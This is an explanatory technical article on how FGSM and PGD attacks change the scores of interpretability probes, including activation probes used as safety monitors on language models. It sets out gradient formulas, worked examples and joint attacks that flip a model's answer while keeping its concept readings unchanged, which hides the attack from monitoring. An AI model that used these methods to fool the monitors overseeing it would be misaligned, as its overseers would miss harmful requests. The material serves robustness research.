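# How gradient-based adversarial attacks such as FGSM and PGD affect interpretability probes

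## What a probe is and what a small perturbation is

A probe is a small classifier that detects a concept from a neural network's internal activations. The concept can be almost anything a person can label, such as whether a photograph shows something striped or whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack. Researchers use probes to find out what a network has computed on the way to its answer, and at least one company now runs them as safety monitors on a deployed language model. A gradient-based adversarial attack is a method for finding a small change to a network's input that causes a large change in something the network computes. Researchers designed the best-known attacks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD), to make image classifiers give wrong answers. Because a probe on a classifier shares all of the classifier's layers up to the one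 it reads, a change that disturbs the classifier's answer may also disturb the probe's.

### How a linear probe works

A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous layer's list. The list a layer produces for a given input is called that layer's activation. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, takes a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, and the last of its sixteen main blocks outputs a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position. A language model has one activation per layer for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its text.

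A linear probe turns an activation *h* into a single score, *s* = *w*·*h* + *b*, by multiplying each entry of *h* by a weight, adding up the products and adding a constant. To train it, an experimenter runs labelled inputs through the network, records the activations at the chosen layer, and adjusts *w* and *b* so that inputs with the concept score high and inputs without it score low. The usual training objective is the logistic loss, also called binary cross-entropy. The loss is log(1 + exp(−*s*)) for an example that has the concept and log(1 + exp(*s*)) for one that lacks it, so it is almost zero for a confident correct score and roughly |*s*| for a confident wrong one. The network's weights stay fixed while the probe is trained, which is why people call the network a frozen backbone.

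Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared such probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, which measure it without disturbing it. They also noted that the training problem is convex, so it has no poor local minima and a high error reflects the activations rather than bad luck in training. On ResNet-50 they trained a separate probe after each block to predict the image's class. The error fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last. Some of that fall may come from the later blocks being wider, since the probes read one pooled number per channel and the channel count grows from 256 to 2,048. But the error also fell from 77% to 51% across the six blocks with 1,024 channels, so width cannot explain all of it.

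Deeper layers cannot contain more information about the image than earlier ones, because each layer computes its output from the one before. They do make the information easier for a linear classifier to use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion and the same file printed as hexadecimal code. Both contain the same information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only in the picture.

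A good probe result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. In the same paper, probes on the random layers of an untrained network for handwritten digits cut the error from 8% to 2%. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method in language research, adds several cautions. A flexible probe can memorise its training data, so some researchers train a second probe on scrambled labels and count only the difference between the two accuracies. Linear probes tend to do well on this check, while more complex ones tend to do badly. Belinkov's main criticism is that a probe shows only a correlation. The concept can be decoded from the activation, but the network may not use it to compute its answer. This matters a good deal for adversarial attacks, because an attack designed to change the answer need not move the activation along a direction that the answer does not depend on.

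### From a score to a decision

A score becomes a decision when someone compares it with a threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind does this to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes use the activations of every token in a prompt at one fixed layer near the middle of the model. The simplest probe computes the weighted sum for each token and averages these sums over the prompt. If the score exceeds the threshold, the system can intervene. The language model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe selected in the paper, which is more elaborate than the linear version, costs over 10,000 times less to run than a language model doing the same job.

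Such a detector can fail by flagging a harmless input (a false positive) or missing a harmful one (a false negative). The common metrics weigh these two failures differently.

- **Accuracy** is the share of all decisions that are correct. It misleads when one class is rare. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a probe that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate.
- **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one: 0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect separation.
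- **Recall at a fixed false-positive rate** is the share of positives that the probe catches once the threshold is set so that it wrongly flags, say, 1% of negatives.

For a monitor under attack, recall at a fixed false-positive rate is the metric to look at. Suppose a probe scores every harmful input above every harmless one, and its operator sets the threshold at a 1% false-positive rate. An attacker then lowers each harmful score until it is above only 98% of the harmless ones. AUROC falls from 1 to 0.98, which still looks excellent, but recall at that threshold falls from 100% to zero.

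A probe's accuracy can also collapse without an attack. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that a probe on Gemma-3-4b-it, a small open language model, distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones with 99.6% accuracy on data like its training set. The same probe's accuracy was 29.5% on HarmBench, a different collection of harmful requests. Researchers who attack a probe therefore also need to measure its accuracy on the same inputs without the attack, or they may attribute to the attack a drop caused by a change of dataset.

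### What counts as small

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also requires the changed input to look natural. With images, people often cannot tell the two versions apart. An attack on a probe succeeds when it makes the probe's decision wrong, whether or not the network's own answer changes.

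The size of a perturbation is usually measured with a norm, which assigns a single length to a whole list of changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The perturbation budget ε is the largest length the attacker may use. Under an ℓ∞ budget, as *Feature Squeezing* (2017) describes it, the same ε limits each dimension of the input separately, so the attacker may alter every pixel at once as long as none changes by more than ε.

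A common budget for colour images is ε = 8/255. Digital images usually store each colour value as an 8-bit whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts it between 0 and 1. The budget therefore lets each stored value move up or down by at most 8, about 3% of the full range. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so a perturbation that changes every value by 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that an 8-bit image discards any difference below 1/255.

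The number ε means little without the norm and the kind of data. *Is PGD-Adversarial Training Necessary?* (2018) reports results at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 but at 0.3, nearly ten times as much, for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Goodfellow and colleagues defend perturbations of that size for MNIST because its pixels are essentially ink or no ink, and people can easily read the altered digits. A perturbation that is small in one norm can also be large in another. In *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, Akhtar and Mian (2018) describe an attack that changed a single pixel and succeeded on 71% of the images tested. That is the smallest possible change in the ℓ0 norm, which counts changed pixels, but the pixel's value may change by most of its range. None of these norms fits text well, because an attacker has to swap whole tokens to change a sentence.

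A small perturbation does damage because of its direction. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) shows this by comparing adversarial changes with random noise on a small MNIST network. Adversarial changes with a root mean square of 0.058 per pixel reduced the network's accuracy on the training images to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 1.7 times as large, caused no errors.

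### How the two subjects met

Szegedy and colleagues named adversarial examples in 2013, in a paper that also contains what was in effect an early probe attack. They trained a car detector on the last-layer features of a large frozen network, then altered photographs of cars imperceptibly until the detector missed them. They showed only a handful of pictures and gave no success rate. Their search method was slow, and a year later Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with FGSM, which takes a single step computed from one gradient. They showed that FGSM works even on a very simple model. At ε = 0.25, it raised the error of a logistic regression that told 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. A linear probe is the same kind of model, but its inputs are activations instead of pixels. Belinkov traces the first probe-like studies to 2015, in research on word representations, and Alain and Bengio applied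 linear probes to the layers of image networks in 2016. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues argued for PGD, which takes many small gradient steps and returns to the allowed region after each. Akhtar and Mian note that the ℓ∞ version of PGD is equivalent to an existing iterative attack, BIM, but Mądry and colleagues supplied evidence that PGD is close to the strongest possible attack that relies on gradients alone. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recounts later work showing that FGSM makes models look safer than they are, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls PGD the standard benchmark attack.

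### Five possible targets

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes an attack by the attacker's goal, the changes the attacker may make, and what the attacker knows. When a probe reads from the network, the attacker has more possible goals, and experiments that sound alike can differ in which goal the attacker pursues.

An *output attack*, which has the classic goal of changing the model's answer, is designed to make a classifier give a wrong class. It takes no account of any probe, so any effect on a probe is a side effect. In *Analysing Adversarial Attacks with Linear Probing*, Poupart, Kerboua and colleagues (2024) tested this type of attack on an image classifier, with one probe per concept.

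A *probe attack* is designed to change the probe's score, regardless of its effect on the model's answer. A linear probe is one more layer on top of the frozen ones, so a white-box attacker, who knows the weights of the probe and the frozen layers, can compute gradients through the probe just as through the classifier.

A *joint attack* changes the model's answer and the output of one or more probes together. A related attack changes the answer but leaves the concept readings unchanged, which would hide the attack from anyone monitoring them. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) describes a version of PGD that applies this second attack to image models that predict concepts alongside the class. At each step, the algorithm identifies concept predictions that are close to flipping and cancels or reverses the pixel changes that would flip them. It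 sometimes fails to find a solution.

An attacker can also tamper with the labelled examples used to train a probe, without changing the input or the network. Some concept probes learn from only a few example images, and *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) calls those images "a single point of failure" for the whole method. One corrupted set of examples spoils the probe's reading of every later input, whereas the other attacks need either a new perturbation for each input or one that works for many.

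The last target is the activation. An experimenter with access to the network's internals can add a vector to an activation partway through the computation, without changing the input, and observe the effect. Ordinary users cannot do this, so it is mainly a research tool. A budget in pixel units does not apply to activations, and their scale can also change. When Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed hidden layers during training, networks with unbounded activations made those activations very large, so the added perturbation was small by comparison.

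### Two ways for a reading to be true

In an example from Poupart and colleagues, a probe for the concept "ovaloid" should respond to a photograph of a lemon. Suppose an output attack makes the classifier label the lemon an orange, and a probe for "round" gives a high score. That reading is false of the photograph, which still shows a lemon, but it may well be true of the activation, if the network now represents the object as round. In that case, the probe is reliable if "reliable" means that its readings are true of the representation, but not if it means that they are true of the input.

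Attacks on images move a network's internal representations, so what an image shows can differ from what the network represents. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) measured distances in the last convolutional layer of image classifiers. Many adversarial images lay unusually far from real images of their original class, and the great majority lay close to real images of the class the attacker had chosen. *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024) examined the concepts that make up such representations, for instance in an image of a fire truck attacked to pass for a taxi. It found that attacks changed the weight and ranking of concepts, and that strong attacks replaced some of them. Attackers can also change representations deliberately. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) altered images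 imperceptibly so that their internal representations mimicked those of quite different images. If a picture of a lemon were altered this way, a probe that still output "lemon" would misdescribe what the network represents.

None of these studies establishes that a given probe's reading is faithful to the representation. An activation can change a lot overall without moving along the one direction that a "round" probe uses. The reading can also be wrong about both the object and the representation. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) mentions one explanation of adversarial examples, which is that they push data away from the region where natural inputs lie. A probe trained only on natural activations was never fitted to data outside that region, so a high "round" score there might not reflect anything the network treats as roundness. One partial check is to train a new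 probe on attacked activations. If it can still tell round objects from oval ones by their true shape, the information survived and the original probe was using the wrong direction. Belinkov's caution applies here too, because the network may no longer use the information that a new probe recovers.

Which sense matters depends on what the probe is used for. Someone studying why a classifier mistook a lemon for an orange needs the probe's output to match the representation, and a reading of "round" may help explain the mistake. The operator of a safety monitor needs to know whether the request is harmful. If an attacker has altered the representation of a harmful request so that the probe correctly reads it as "harmless", the monitor will miss the request.

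## How FGSM and PGD find a perturbation that changes a probe's score

To change a probe's score, an attacker must decide whether to raise or lower each number in the input. A 224 by 224 pixel image with three colour channels has 150,528 numbers, so trying out combinations is impractical. FGSM and PGD instead use the gradient of the score, which lists how fast the score changes as each input number increases.

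### The gradient of a probe's score

The probe reads the activation, but the attacker changes the input. To connect the two, write the score as a function of the input *x*:

*s*(*x*) = *w*·*h*(*x*) + *b*

Here *h*(*x*) is the activation that the backbone computes at the probe's layer. A small increase in one input number *x*ⱼ changes many entries of the activation at once, and each of those entries affects the score in proportion to its probe weight. The chain rule adds up these effects:

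∂*s*/∂*x*ⱼ = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ · ∂*h*ᵢ/∂*x*ⱼ

The derivatives ∂*h*ᵢ/∂*x*ⱼ form a matrix *J*, the Jacobian, with one row per entry of the activation and one column per input number. The gradient of the score is *J*ᵀ*w*.

For the last block of ResNet-50, *J* would have about 15 billion entries, but the attack doesn't need to compute *J* itself. Backpropagation starts from *w* at the probe's layer and works backwards one layer at a time, computing *J*ᵀ*w* in a single pass. It doesn't use the layers above the probe. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) describes an attack that also backpropagates from an internal layer to the image, but its objective is to reduce the Euclidean distance between the activation and a target activation.

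Most attack formulas use the gradient of a loss instead of the score. For a linear probe, the difference hardly matters. If the input has the concept, the gradient of the logistic loss is −*J*ᵀ*w* / (1 + exp(*s*)). The denominator is always positive, so it changes the gradient's length but not the sign of any entry. Raising the loss therefore lowers the score. When the probe is very confident, however, the factor 1/(1 + exp(*s*)) is tiny, and a careless implementation in 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly zero once *s* exceeds about 17. The attack then stops changing the input, even though the probe is no more robust. Using the gradient of the score avoids this problem.

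### One step along the sign

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original input. It discards the size of each entry, keeps the sign, and moves every input number by the full budget ε in the direction that helps the attacker. To lower a probe's score:

*x*′ = *x* − ε · sign(*J*ᵀ*w*)

To raise the score, the attacker changes the minus to a plus. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* notes that, for images, a last step clips any value outside the valid range, such as 0 to 255.

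In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) distinguish untargeted from targeted attacks on classifiers with many classes. An untargeted attack moves up the gradient of the loss for the true class and succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack moves down the gradient of the loss for one chosen wrong class. The two are the same for a yes-or-no probe, because making "present" less likely makes "absent" more likely. They differ a good deal on ImageNet, a large set of photographs with a thousand classes. Untargeted FGSM caused errors on 63% to 69% of images at budgets from 2 to 32 on the 0–255 scale. When the researchers instead took repeated small steps towards the class that the network considered least likely, the error exceeded 99%.

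A network with three inputs and a two-number activation is small enough to attack by hand. Suppose its activation is *h* = *Ax*, where the rows of *A* are (1, −2, 0.5) and (0.5, 1, −1), and the probe has weights *w* = (2, −1) and no constant. The input *x* = (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) produces the activation (0.25, 0.15), so the score is 2 × 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.35, and the probe classifies the concept as present.

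Because *h* is linear, its Jacobian is *A*, and the gradient of the score is *A*ᵀ*w* = (1.5, −5, 2). With ε = 0.05, FGSM lowers the first and third inputs and raises the second, which gives *x*′ = (0.45, 0.25, 0.25). The activation becomes (0.075, 0.225) and the score becomes −0.075, so the probe now classifies the concept as absent. Of the eight ways to move each of the three inputs up or down by 0.05, only this one makes the score negative.

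### How far a small change can move the score

The same example shows where the limits on an attack come from. If *h* is linear, a perturbation δ changes the score by exactly *g*·δ, where *g* = *J*ᵀ*w*. Under an ℓ∞ budget, no entry of δ can exceed ε in size, so no term *g*ⱼδⱼ can exceed ε|*g*ⱼ|. Adding the terms gives the largest possible change:

|*g*·δ| ≤ ε · Σⱼ|*g*ⱼ| = ε‖*J*ᵀ*w*‖₁

FGSM reaches this limit because it makes every term as large as the budget allows and gives them all the same sign. In the example, the limit is 0.05 × (1.5 + 5 + 2) = 0.425, which is the drop from 0.35 to −0.075. The smallest ℓ∞ budget that brings the score to zero is the original score divided by the same sum, 0.35/8.5, or about 0.041.

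An ℓ2 budget leads to a different norm. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |*g*·δ| is at most ‖*g*‖₂‖δ‖₂, with equality when δ points along *g*. To bring the score to zero, δ therefore needs a length of at least

|*s*| / ‖*J*ᵀ*w*‖₂

If the operator uses a threshold τ other than zero, |*s* − τ| replaces |*s*|. In the example, the shortest perturbation is (−0.017, 0.056, −0.022), with length 0.35/5.59, or about 0.063. The best perturbation in one norm is generally not the best in another. This one is shorter than the FGSM perturbation (length 0.087), but it would break the ℓ∞ budget because it moves the second input by more than 0.05.

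A high score is not by itself a sign of robustness. Doubling *w* and *b* doubles every score and the gradient, so the ratio and the smallest perturbation that flips the decision stay the same.

### Why many small changes add up

With three inputs, FGSM does only somewhat better than a lucky guess, but the gap widens as the number of inputs grows. Suppose an image has 3,072 values, as in CIFAR-10, and the gradient has the same size, 0.01, at each of them. At ε = 8/255, FGSM shifts the score by 3,072 × 0.0314 × 0.01, or about 0.96. If the sign of each change is random instead, most of the changes cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of √3,072 × 0.0314 × 0.01, or about 0.017. FGSM's shift is therefore √3,072, or about 55, times the typical random shift, although both perturbations change every value by the same amount. For an image with 150,528 values, the factor is about 388. The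 factor is smaller if the gradient is concentrated in fewer entries. In general, it equals ‖*J*ᵀ*w*‖₁/‖*J*ᵀ*w*‖₂.

Goodfellow and colleagues saw the effect of this cancellation in networks trained on MNIST. A network trained on images with a random ±ε added to each pixel misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without the noise. Including FGSM images in training reduced the error to 17.9%. Random noise almost never points in the direction that increases the loss, so training with it provides too few harmful examples to learn from.

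How fast the largest possible shift grows with image size depends on how the gradient changes. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that if the average weight stays the same size, the shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs *d*. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) corrected this in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. Networks are usually initialised with smaller weights when a neuron has more inputs, by a factor of about 1/√*d*, so the shift grows only as √*d*. They proved this for a broad class of networks before training, whatever their architecture, and found in experiments that the dependence on size persists after training but weakens with stronger regularisation. They studied the gradients of a classifier's loss. A probe's gradient also depends on its own trained weights *w*, which are not random, so applying this growth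 rate to probes is an extrapolation.

### When the straight-line estimate fails

Real networks are not linear, so *J* changes as the input moves, and both formulas become estimates. Their accuracy at realistic budgets is disputed. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that predictions from the gradient alone closely matched the damage they measured. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) studied networks made of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network is exactly linear within each of many small regions of input space. The straight path from an image to its FGSM version crossed more of these regions than a path in a random direction, which the paper takes as evidence against the theory that linearity explains adversarial examples. The two findings are compatible because the number of boundaries a path crosses does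 not determine the estimate's error. If the gradient changes only slightly at each boundary, the total change in the score can still be close to the linear estimate.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) dealt with the problem by applying the ℓ2 formula repeatedly. The algorithm treats the classifier as linear around the current point, moves to where that linear approximation reaches zero, computes a new gradient there, and repeats until the decision changes. It then lengthens the perturbation by 2% to cross the boundary. On the image classifier GoogLeNet, the perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's length, compared with 4.7% for FGSM. This comparison is somewhat unfair to FGSM because it uses ℓ2 to measure an attack designed for ℓ∞. It also gives FGSM a single ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, while DeepFool finds a separate distance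 for each image.

DeepFool does not necessarily find the smallest perturbation either. The shortest path to a smooth boundary meets it at a right angle, but *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) found that DeepFool's perturbations often meet it at other angles. Reporting |*s*|/‖*J*ᵀ*w*‖₂ as a probe's robustness could therefore overstate it.

### Many small steps

PGD recomputes the gradient at each step. The version for an ℓ∞ budget, which Mądry and colleagues used, attacks a probe as follows.

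1. Choose a random starting point by adding to each input number a random amount between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the score at the current point, not at the original input. Takahashi, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *ARDIR*, write this explicitly in their formula.
3. Move every input number by a step size α, smaller than ε, along the sign that lowers the score.
4. Project the result back into the allowed region. For an ℓ∞ budget this means resetting any number that has moved more than ε from its original value to exactly ε away. For images, also clip to the valid range.
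5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps, and keep the lowest score found.

Under an ℓ2 budget, each step moves a distance α along the gradient itself, and the projection shortens any perturbation longer than ε to length ε. Kurakin and colleagues started from the original image instead of a random point. They used α = 1 on the 0–255 pixel scale and took ten steps for a budget of 8.

PGD's small steps help when the score falls at first but rises again farther along the same direction. For example, a probe with a single input *x* might add two ReLU units, ReLU(*x* − 0.03) and ReLU(0.03 − *x*), and subtract 0.01. The score is 0.02 at *x* = 0 and falls until *x* = 0.03. With ε = 0.1, FGSM jumps past this lowest point to *x* = 0.1, where the score is 0.06. Even when PGD starts from the original input, steps of 0.01 take it to *x* = 0.03 after three steps, where the score is −0.01.

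A random start helps with a different failure, in which the gradient is zero in the direction that matters. Let the activation be (*x*₁, ReLU(*x*₂)) and the score *s* = *x*₁ − 3·ReLU(*x*₂). At the input (0.2, −0.05) the score is 0.2. Because *x*₂ is negative, small changes to it have no effect on the score, so the gradient is (1, 0). With ε = 0.1, FGSM lowers *x*₁ to 0.1 and doesn't change *x*₂, so the score falls to 0.1 and the probe's decision stays the same. The estimate ε‖*J*ᵀ*w*‖₁ is 0.1, less than the original score of 0.2, so an analyst who relied on it would conclude that no allowed perturbation can flip the probe's decision.

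But the budget allows *x*₂ to rise to 0.05, and when *x*₂ is above zero, increasing it lowers the score three times as much as decreasing *x*₁ by the same amount. Suppose PGD starts at (0.22, 0.01), where the gradient is (1, −3). With α = 0.025, the first step reaches (0.195, 0.035) and a score of 0.09. The second step would raise *x*₂ to 0.06, but the projection returns it to 0.05, giving (0.17, 0.05) and a score of 0.02. The next three steps lower *x*₁ to its limit of 0.1, where the score is 0.1 − 0.15 = −0.05 and the probe's decision has flipped.

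PGD succeeded here mainly because of its random starting point, rather than its number of steps. Starting from the original input, it would follow the gradient (1, 0) at every step and finish at 0.1, just like FGSM. Only a quarter of the random starting points have *x*₂ above zero, so a single run fails three times out of four, but ten runs from separate starts have about a 94% chance of at least one success. The ℓ2 formula is also wrong at this point, because it gives a distance of 0.2 to the boundary when the boundary point (0.165, 0.055) is only 0.111 away.

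Starting points usually matter less on real image classifiers than in this example. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The resulting perturbations were nearly at right angles to one another, but their final losses were very similar, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues rate PGD highly among gradient-based attacks for this reason. Repeated starts can still uncover additional errors, because a small difference in final loss is enough to flip an input close to the boundary. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) attributes the additional errors to wider exploration of the input space. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that an attack with 100 steps and no restarts lowered accuracy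 only from 57.4% to 57.2%, while 1,000 restarts lowered it to 52.9% on a subset of 1,000 images.

The difference between one step and many can be far larger. Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier on one-step attacks. At a budget of 8, it correctly classified 74.5% of images under a one-step attack, almost as many as without an attack, but only 3.0% under the iterative attack towards the least likely class. Training had taught the network to handle one-step perturbations, but other perturbations within the same budget still caused errors. A probe that withstands FGSM could likewise be vulnerable to other perturbations within the same budget.

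### Attacking the model and the probe together

A joint attack needs a loss with two parts:

*L* = *L*(model) + λ · *L*(probe)

The attacker's loss has one term for the model and one for the probe. Each term is small when the model or probe gives the output the attacker wants, and λ sets the weight of the probe term relative to the model term. The attacker adds the gradients of the two weighted terms and uses FGSM or PGD to perturb the input in a direction that lowers the total loss.

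The three-input network from above shows how this differs from attacking either component alone. Suppose the model answers "yes" when the sum of the two activation entries minus 0.29 is positive. On the original input, this value is 0.11, so the model answers "yes". The gradient of this value is (1.5, −1, −0.5), which has the same signs as the probe's gradient (1.5, −5, 2) for the first two inputs but not for the third. All three attacks in the table have an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05.

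| Attack | Change to the input | Model's score | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 0) | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Output attack | (−0.05, 0.05, 0.05) | −0.04 | 0.125 |
| Probe attack | (−0.05, 0.05, −0.05) | 0.01 | −0.075 |
| Joint attack | (−0.05, 0.05, −0.02) | −0.005 | −0.015 |

The output attack flips the model's answer and lowers the probe's score by almost two thirds, but the probe still reports the concept. The probe attack flips the probe's decision but not the model's answer. Flipping both requires an intermediate value for the third input. Minimizing a weighted sum of the two scores won't find that value, because the sum is linear and its minimum is at a corner of the allowed region, where every input has moved by the full 0.05 (except at λ = 0.25, where all points along one edge tie). No corner flips both decisions, so the attacker needs a loss that levels off once one decision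 flips, leaving the rest of the budget for flipping the other.

*Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations* (2024) uses such a loss against image classifiers. Its second target is an interpreter rather than a probe. An interpreter highlights the parts of an image that mattered for the classifier's answer. The two goals compete because perturbations that fool the classifier tend to fall on the most informative parts of the image, which the interpreter also highlights. The attack therefore replaces the classifier's loss with a constant once that loss drops below a set level, so that the optimisation then works only on the interpreter.

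An earlier paper, *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018), attacks the same pair with the opposite aim for the interpreter. It changes the classifier's prediction as much as possible while changing the highlighted regions as little as possible. The paper conjectures that this works because a classifier and its interpreter are partly independent of each other. In the small network, this partial independence corresponds to the two gradients not being parallel. If they were parallel, an attacker could not change one score without changing the other in proportion.

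### Subtracting the attack from the margin

A probe's margin on an input is its score, with the sign reversed if the concept is absent, so a positive margin means a correct decision. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, subtract from this margin the largest reduction an attacker could cause. In the text attacks they analyse, the attacker paraphrases a sentence, and a second network, the proxy, measures how far the paraphrase has moved from the original meaning. The budget η is the largest distance allowed in the proxy's activations. They apply this to the final linear layer of FinBERT, a financial sentiment classifier, but the mathematics is the same for a linear probe on a frozen backbone.

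Because text is discrete, they describe small paraphrases approximately, by a list of continuous coordinates *u*. Let *J* be the Jacobian of the attacked network's activation with respect to *u*, and *J*ₚ that of the proxy's. The squared distance in the proxy is then approximately *u*ᵀ*Bu*, where *B* = *J*ₚᵀ*J*ₚ. To first order, the largest change in the score within the budget is η√(*w*ᵀ*S*(*x*)*w*), where *S*(*x*) = *JB*⁻¹*J*ᵀ. The argument is again Cauchy–Schwarz, after a change of coordinates that makes the proxy's distance an ordinary Euclidean length. With *y* = 1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent, the adjusted margin is

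*y*(*w*·*h*(*x*) + *b*) − η√(*w*ᵀ*S*(*x*)*w*)

If this is positive, the decision is correct and, as far as the linear approximation holds, no paraphrase within the budget can change it.

For an attack on an image with a plain ℓ2 budget, there is no proxy and *B* is the identity matrix, so *S*(*x*) reduces to *JJ*ᵀ. The subtracted term becomes η‖*J*ᵀ*w*‖₂, and the adjusted margin of a correct decision reaches zero exactly when η = |*s*|/‖*J*ᵀ*w*‖₂, the same smallest perturbation as before. This reduction fails for any other *B*. It also fails for the ℓ∞ budget of FGSM and the usual PGD, where the term to subtract is ε‖*J*ᵀ*w*‖₁, which no choice of *B* reproduces in general. In the three-input example, where the margin is 0.35, an ℓ2 budget of 0.05 leaves an adjusted margin of 0.07, while an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 leaves −0.075.

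The matrix shows more directly than the earlier formulas how far an attacker can push the activation in each direction. In the example, *AA*ᵀ has the eigenvalues 6.25 and 1.25. The probe's weights (2, −1) lie along the first eigenvector, the direction in which changes to the input move the activation most. A second probe with weights (1, 2) has the same length and reads the same activation, but lies along the other eigenvector. Its score is 0.55 and its gradient is (2, 0, −1.5), so FGSM at ε = 0.05 lowers the score only to 0.375. Two probes on one layer can differ greatly in how easily an attacker fools them. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari use the largest eigenvalue as a worst case over all readouts of a given length, and they note that it can be far too pessimistic for a particular readout.

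They also bound the error of the linear approximation. If *r* is the largest deviation from linearity within the budget, a flip is certain when η√(*w*ᵀ*S*(*x*)*w*) exceeds the size of the score by more than *r*, and impossible when it falls short by more than *r*. In between, the analysis is inconclusive. For networks with bounded second derivatives, *r* shrinks as η², but this guarantee does not extend to ReLU units, which have kinks like the one that caused the flip in the PGD example above. Turning the adjusted margin into a guarantee for a network requires certified bounds on *r* that hold for every perturbation in the region.

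A useful measure for a whole dataset is the share of inputs on which an attacker could flip the probe's decision at a given perturbation budget. If the probe is fixed before the inputs are sampled, the share measured on 1,000 random inputs is, with 95% confidence, within about 4.3 percentage points of the true share at all budgets simultaneously. This bound does not apply to inputs used to train the probe. The share includes only flips predicted by the linear approximation. It also counts flips that correct a wrong decision, whereas the adjusted margin treats a wrong decision as an error before any attack.

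### Probes that are not linear

Some probes replace the weighted sum with a small neural network *g*. The gradient of the score is then *J*ᵀ∇*g*(*h*), where the gradient of *g* at the current activation replaces *w*. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari make the same substitution in their analysis. FGSM and PGD run as before, with backpropagation passing through a few more layers. But ∇*g* changes as the activation moves, so the local formulas can fail even if the backbone is linear. A ReLU inside the probe can also keep FGSM from finding a direction, as the ReLU in the backbone did.

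Probes on language models also have to combine the activations of many tokens into one score. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists several ways to do this, which lead to different gradients. In the table, *h*ⱼ is the activation of token *j*, and *n* is the number of tokens.

| Method | Score | Gradient with respect to *h*ⱼ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | average of *w*·*h*ₖ over all tokens | *w*/*n* |
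| Last token | *w*·*h*ₙ | *w* for the last token, 0 for the others |
| Maximum | largest *w*·*h*ₖ | *w* for the highest-scoring token, 0 for the others |
| Attention | Σₖ *a*ₖ(*v*·*h*ₖ) | *a*ⱼ[*v* + (*v*·*h*ⱼ − *s*)*q*] |

To get the gradient with respect to the input, the attacker multiplies each token's entry in the activation gradient by the transpose of that token's Jacobian and adds the results. Even a probe that reads only the last token depends on earlier ones, because the backbone mixes information from them into the last token's activation.

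An attention probe learns two vectors. The value vector *v* determines what each token contributes, and the query vector *q* determines how much the token counts, through weights *a*ₖ proportional to exp(*q*·*h*ₖ) that add up to 1. Kramár and colleagues point out that these weights depend on the activations, whereas in a mean they are constant. This gives an attacker a second way to change the score, which appears in the table as the term with *q*. Suppose one token has a value of 4 and a *q*·*h* of 2, and another has 0 for both. Their weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the score is 3.5. If a perturbation swaps the weights, the score falls to 0.48, although neither token's value has changed. In the table's formula, a token with almost no weight also has almost no gradient, so a single step can miss a token that would strongly affect the score if its weight rose.

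Taking the maximum over tokens causes a similar problem. Kramár and colleagues do this in their MultiMax probe, which takes the highest value over all tokens separately for each of several learned value vectors. The gradient involves only the tokens with those highest values. Once an attacker pushes one of them below the runner-up, the runner-up sets the maximum for that vector, and the gradient changes abruptly. FGSM cannot account for this change, while PGD uses the new gradient at its next step.

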